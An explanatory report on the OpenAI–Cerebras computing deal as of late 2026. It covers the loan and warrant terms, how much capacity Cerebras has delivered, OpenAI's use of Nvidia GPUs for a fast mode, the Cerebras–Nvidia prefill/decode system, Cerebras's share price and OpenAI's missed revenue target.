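In the most criticized form of circular financing, a supplier gives its customer the money to buy its products, as in Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's loan to Cerebras went from customer to supplier, so Cerebras was not using it to pay for its own sales. Cerebras needed capital before it could deliver anything. Its cash and securities at the end of 2025 would not have covered the minimum rent on the Canadian data center it leased three months later.

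Most of the $20 billion also has to come from outside the companies' mutual financing. Even if OpenAI sold, at the offering price, all the shares it is likely to receive for its original order, it would still need at least $16.5 billion from its own customers and investors. In return for its spending, OpenAI receives computing capacity that it can use to serve paying customers, so the deal differs from one in which two companies pay each other for services neither needs.

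Seventy percent of the warrant vests as Cerebras delivers capacity, so supporters can also rightly argue that this part rewards real purchases. That argument doesn't apply to the shares released by the loan and the market value. Cerebras's accounts show investors the discount, but value it at the December 2025 share price, which was less than half the offering price.

The warrant probably influenced OpenAI's decision, as any large discount would. Unlike the personal shareholdings, the warrant was part of the terms the two companies negotiated, and Cerebras disclosed it to investors before they bought shares.

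## Has the partnership delivered since it was signed?

OpenAI launched a fast coding model on Cerebras's machines in February 2026, the month after announcing the deal, and added a fast tier of a newer model in August. But judging by its revenue, Cerebras was probably running much less for OpenAI by the third quarter than the 250 megawatts reportedly due in 2026. In early October, OpenAI chose Nvidia's GPUs for its next fast mode. Cerebras and Nvidia then agreed to combine their machines in one system. Three days later, a report about OpenAI's finances cut Cerebras's share price by almost 18 percent.

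### The first products

The companies' stated aim was "faster response times when running AI models", as Bloomberg Government put it on the day of the announcement. The partnership's first milestone, according to the research firm Sacra, was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a variant of OpenAI's coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI released it as a research preview, an early version it could still change or withdraw, for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month.

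At 1,000 tokens per second, a coding agent writes 20,000 tokens in 20 seconds. For a programmer waiting on the output, that is most of the improvement OpenAI wanted.

Codex-Spark showed that Cerebras could run one of OpenAI's closed models for paying customers. In August 2025, the only OpenAI model Cerebras had run was gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download. The speed of Codex-Spark alone doesn't show how much the wafer contributed, because Codex-Spark is a small model, and small models also run faster than large ones on GPUs. OpenAI released it less than ten weeks after signing the contract, so engineers had probably begun adapting it before the signing, and Cerebras probably ran it on machines it already had.

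The second product, released in August, was the Ultrafast tier of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cerebras presented itself as OpenAI's launch partner for that model in its second-quarter results. This was a more important test than Codex-Spark because OpenAI was now using Cerebras's wafers for one of its main models, not just a specialized coding version.

OpenAI may also have planned to charge much more for speed. On September 25 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, where 杨 writes, reported that OpenAI was preparing a $500 "Pro Max" subscription with the fastest versions of Codex and another product, Work, possibly using Cerebras's capacity. A high price would suit hardware that is expensive per token, but it would also limit the number of users.

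Greg Brockman said in January that the deal would help speed up ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users. The partnership's first product, a preview for Pro subscribers, gave some programmers much faster answers, but it could reach only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and changed little for most of them.

### How much of the first 250 megawatts is running?

Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity "live and under-contract" by August 2026, all of it due by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026). If Cerebras delivers 250 megawatts a year to OpenAI, it will need 500 by then, leaving about 100 for other customers. But the 600-megawatt total combines machines already in service with buildings that Cerebras has only leased, and it doesn't show how much capacity OpenAI is using.

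Finding finished buildings was a problem from the start. In *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, Dina (2026) reported in June that a shortage of data center space was reducing Cerebras's profit margins. The company's temporary solution was expensive. Bob Komin, its chief financial officer, told analysts that Cerebras was renting back capacity it had earlier installed with an existing client (Quartz, 2026). He did not name the client in that explanation, but G42 is a plausible candidate, since it had bought more of Cerebras's machines than anyone else and kept many of them in the United States.

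Komin expected the arrangement to reduce the gross margin on cloud and services by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026. At the first quarter's cloud revenue of $79.8 million, that would reduce gross profit by $8 million to $12 million per quarter. Cerebras was therefore willing to give up a good part of its profit to get machines sooner, as one would expect of a supplier that risks losing its largest contract if it misses delivery deadlines.

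Revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity OpenAI was using. OpenAI accounted for 34 percent of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue, Prior reports. In August Cerebras had forecast $214 million to $216 million for that quarter in core revenue, its own adjusted measure. At the middle of that range, OpenAI's share would be:

0.34 × $215 million = $73 million

If OpenAI pays for each batch of machines for four years, the contract's minimum price is about $6.7 million per megawatt per year, or $1.67 million per quarter. At that price, $73 million would pay for an average of 44 megawatts over a quarter. With three-year terms, the yearly price is higher, and $73 million would pay for 33 megawatts. If Cerebras had installed the 250 megawatts at a steady pace from January, an average of about 156 megawatts would have been in service during the third quarter.

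The estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more. Even if Cerebras beat its forecast and recorded $300 million in revenue, OpenAI's share would pay for only about 61 megawatts. The discount for OpenAI's warrant makes reported revenue somewhat lower than the fees, and Cerebras may not start recording revenue until some time after it installs a machine. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap. Cerebras was most likely leaving much of the first year's capacity for the last months of 2026 or for 2027.

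Cerebras's own forecasts are consistent with this. Core revenue was $191.3 million in the first quarter and $209.9 million in the second. In August, Cerebras forecast $880 million to $890 million for the full year. That implied about $269 million in the fourth quarter, 25 percent more than it expected in the third. According to Prior, by December analysts expected about $950 million for 2026 and $3 billion for 2027.

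A slow start does not necessarily put Cerebras in breach of the contract. The exact deadlines are confidential, and the year was not over. Cerebras had also told investors before its listing that it expected to earn only about $3.7 billion of its order backlog by the end of 2027. The analysts' forecasts for the two years total a similar $3.95 billion, although they also include new orders. Most of the growth would have to come in 2027.

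On November 12, Andrew Feldman said that business with OpenAI had grown from the second quarter to the third and that he expected further growth, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras Systems首席执行官：OpenAI业务* (2026). Cloud revenue had almost quadrupled in the second quarter from a year earlier, which Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* linked to OpenAI's growing use. OpenAI was using more of Cerebras's capacity each quarter, but it had started from a very low level for a 750-megawatt contract.

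### Why did OpenAI choose Nvidia for GPT-6.1 Sol?

OpenAI ran its next fast product, an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.1 Sol, on GPUs from Cerebras's competitor Nvidia, CNBC reported. Cerebras's shares lost 20 percent in a week and fell to their lowest price since the listing, according to 杨. Sam Altman responded on X that Friday, calling Cerebras a close partner and writing that the two companies were working together closely on speed. The shares rose more than 10 percent at one point the following Monday.

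Many investors thought that OpenAI was moving its most important inference work to Nvidia. The timing supports this view, since Cerebras was the launch partner for GPT-5.6 Sol in August but did not have the same role for its successor about two months later. GPUs had also become faster. SemiAnalysis had found that better software more than tripled the speed of eight Nvidia GPUs for a single user. If GPUs are fast enough for the Ultrafast product, OpenAI has less need for Cerebras's wafers, and it can switch the GPUs to other work when demand for speed is low.

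Analysts at the bank Citi disagreed. They thought it was too early to draw conclusions because they expected AI laboratories to launch their newest models on their internal chips first and move them later to outside suppliers or Cerebras's cloud. They left their forecasts of Cerebras's revenue through 2028 unchanged.

There is a good technical reason for such a delay. OpenAI trains its models on GPUs, so a new model already runs on them when training ends. To run it on Cerebras hardware, engineers must divide its layers among many wafers, adapt the software and check that its answers are still as good. A company that releases new models every few months may not want to wait for that work. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol by the middle of November, so a Cerebras version of GPT-6.1 Sol could have been out of date within weeks.

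However, Citi's explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol well. If new models normally reach Cerebras late, Cerebras's role in that launch was an exception. The explanation would be more plausible if OpenAI later brought GPT-6.1 Sol or one of its successors to Cerebras.

OpenAI may also have chosen Nvidia because Cerebras had too few machines available, regardless of their speed. A large model needs at least 20 wafers to run at all, and many more to serve a popular product. Cerebras was already renting back machines from a client to meet demand. If it was running only about 30 to 60 megawatts for OpenAI, it may not have had room for another large model without removing an older one. No one at either company has publicly given this reason, but it fits the revenue figures.

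Altman's post does not settle the matter, because OpenAI could be a close partner of Cerebras and still prefer GPUs for a particular model. He and OpenAI also owned Cerebras shares, so they gained when investors believed him. Feldman's November figures do not settle it either, because they cover the third quarter, which ended at about the time of the Ultrafast decision. His prediction of further growth is more relevant, but OpenAI's fees would grow anyway as Cerebras delivered more machines.

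Under the contract, OpenAI has to pay for capacity that Cerebras delivers on time, even if OpenAI runs its products elsewhere. A move to Nvidia would therefore do little damage to Cerebras's revenue in the next few years, which may be why Citi did not change its forecasts. It would matter more when OpenAI decides whether to extend its use of the machines or order the optional 1.25 gigawatts, because OpenAI would have no reason to do either if the machines it already had were idle.

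### Nvidia reads the prompt, Cerebras writes the answer

On December 1 Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration in which each company's hardware handles one of the two stages of inference. NVIDIA describes a system that works as follows:

1. A GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Nvidia GPUs, reads the whole prompt (prefill) and produces the KV cache.
2. The rack sends the cache over a fast network to Cerebras's CS-3 machines.
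3. The CS-3 machines use it to write the answer (decode).
4. Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software, coordinates the two stages.

The division makes economic sense because prefill mainly requires arithmetic, which costs more on the wafer than on GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that 24 CS-3 machines cost as much as five GB300 racks, which contain 360 GPUs, so one CS-3 costs about as much as 15 GPUs. Those 15 GPUs can perform about 200 quadrillion calculations per second, compared with 15.6 quadrillion for one wafer. For the same money, a customer gets about 13 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia, though with less precise numbers.

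A wafer that no longer has to process prompts can spend all its time generating answers, so the same number of wafers can serve more users. Coding agents should benefit most because their prompts are very long, with a median of about 96,300 tokens in SemiAnalysis's sample, and their answers are often short.

Moving the cache takes little time. For gpt-oss-120B, the cache of a 96,300-token prompt is about 3.6 gigabytes. The CS-3's external connection carries 150 gigabytes per second, so the transfer takes about 24 milliseconds. By comparison, writing a 1,000-token answer takes 576 milliseconds at the 1,735 tokens per second that Cerebras reported in April. A user would hardly notice the transfer unless many requests were competing for the same connection.

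The arrangement doesn't solve the wafer's shortage of memory, because the cache must still be on the wafer while the model generates its response. Two wafers running gpt-oss-120B have room for only about six conversations of that length at a time, whichever machine processes the prompts.

Cerebras planned to offer the combined system in its own cloud before the end of 2026, and some customers had begun installing it in their data centers. The companies plan to pair Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks with Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027. They are also considering NVLink Fusion, which would let other companies' processors use Nvidia's chip-to-chip connections.

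For OpenAI, the collaboration makes the October choice less either-or. It could run a future fast mode on both kinds of hardware, with its existing GPU software handling the prompts. It would also get more output from scarce wafers. But Nvidia's design puts the GPUs and wafers in one connected cluster, and Cerebras hosts OpenAI's wafers in its own data centers. To use the combined system there, Cerebras or OpenAI would have to install Nvidia racks in those buildings, which were already in short supply.

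Relying on both companies' machines also has a disadvantage for a customer that wanted a "resilient" set of suppliers, because a fast service that needs both stops if either is missing. Nvidia's software would coordinate the system, and Nvidia is one of Cerebras's most direct competitors. Prior suggests Nvidia is interested because it would rather keep half of an agent's inference work than lose all of it to a rival. Cerebras benefits because customers committed to Nvidia can add wafers without replacing their GPUs.

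### Does Cerebras still depend on OpenAI?

Cerebras's order backlog is a better measure of its dependence on OpenAI than its revenue so far, because most of the revenue from OpenAI is still to come. OpenAI accounted for 34 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, well below the 86 percent that came from G42 and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, in 2025.

Cerebras's backlog grew from $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $26 billion in November 2026. The company earned roughly $600 million over that period, so new orders came to about $2 billion. OpenAI's contract is worth more than $20 billion, so OpenAI probably still accounts for at least three-quarters of the backlog, even if all the new orders came from other customers.

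OpenAI's share of Cerebras's revenue should rise as Cerebras delivers more computing capacity. The reported schedule would put an average of 375 megawatts in service for OpenAI in 2027, worth about $2.5 billion at the contract's average price. That is more than 80 percent of the $3 billion in revenue that analysts expect for Cerebras that year. If Cerebras falls behind schedule, both OpenAI's share and total revenue will be lower.

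The March 2026 agreement with Amazon has not changed this yet. Amazon plans to offer Cerebras's inference through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, but only from the first quarter of 2027, according to Zhitong Finance. Amazon is also developing an alternative, its own inference chip called the Trainium3SR, which it presented on the day of the Nvidia announcement. Microsoft became a customer in November. Cerebras also supplies Meta's programming interface for its Llama models, the software company Notion and the security company CrowdStrike, but none of them is known to have placed an order on OpenAI's scale.

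Investors bought shares at $185 in May largely because of revenue that OpenAI had promised for later years. At the end of the first day of trading they valued Cerebras at nearly $95 billion, about 186 times its 2025 revenue. The share price has since reacted strongly to news about OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | News | Cerebras's shares |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | First day of trading | Close at $311, up 68% from the offering price |
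| June 24 | First-quarter results and a warning about margins | Down 10% |
| August | Second-quarter results | Down nearly 20% |
| Early October | OpenAI uses Nvidia GPUs for GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | Down 20% in a week |
| Following Monday | Altman's post | Up more than 10% during the day |
| November 12 | Third-quarter results and Microsoft as a customer | Up 17% |
| December 4 | Report that OpenAI is missing its revenue target | Down almost 18% |

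Cerebras's shares fell in August after the company reported its results. Hardware sales had dropped while cloud revenue rose 281 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*. The falls in October and December were about as large, but both followed news about OpenAI.

Low margins add to the risk. Cerebras's core gross margin was 46.5 percent in the first quarter, and in August the company forecast 38 to 40 percent for the third. Its long-term target is at least 60 percent. Citi warned in October that any further decline could hurt confidence until margins stabilized. The OpenAI contract increases revenue, but for now some of that revenue comes from machines that Cerebras has to rent at high cost.

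### OpenAI misses its revenue target

On December 3 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The outlook must have been a little over $60 billion.

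The Guardian added that OpenAI had struggled to increase its sales since September (quoted in Slashdot, *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off*, 2026). This was the second sell-off in two months prompted by concerns about OpenAI's revenue. On October 8, AI stocks had fallen after a report that the company's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026).

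OpenAI can easily afford what it pays Cerebras now. At the third quarter's estimated $73 million, the bill is about $290 million a year, or 0.6 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Once all 750 megawatts are running, OpenAI would owe about $5 billion a year at the contract's average price, plus rent and electricity. That $5 billion is a tenth of its present revenue, so the December report matters mainly for OpenAI's ability to pay from 2028 onward.

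Cerebras is also one of many companies that OpenAI has committed to pay. The rating agency S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for roughly half of the cloud company Oracle's backlog, which has since grown to $664 billion, according to Prior. If the share is still the same, OpenAI has committed to pay Oracle about 16 times as much as Cerebras. If OpenAI had to cut its spending, Cerebras would be competing with much larger suppliers for what remained.

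One missed target may not mean much. An annualized $50 billion is almost four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and companies often set ambitious targets. 杨 reported in October that OpenAI was also seeking new investment at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion and considering a stock-market listing as early as 2027. It could pay its suppliers with investors' money for some time, as it has done before.

The flat sales are a bigger problem for the argument that led OpenAI to order so much capacity. Its executives had repeatedly said that only access to computing power limited the company's revenue. If revenue stayed about the same from September to November while suppliers were delivering more machines, something else must have been limiting it too. The figures are little help in judging OpenAI's other argument, that faster answers make people use AI more, because few of its customers had access to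 the fast products.

Cerebras's shares closed at $105.36 on December 4, 43 percent below the offering price and 73 percent below their May peak. The 10 million shares that OpenAI acquired in July were worth about $1.06 billion at that price, compared with $1.86 billion at the offering price. Analysts were more optimistic, with an average price target of $210.18.
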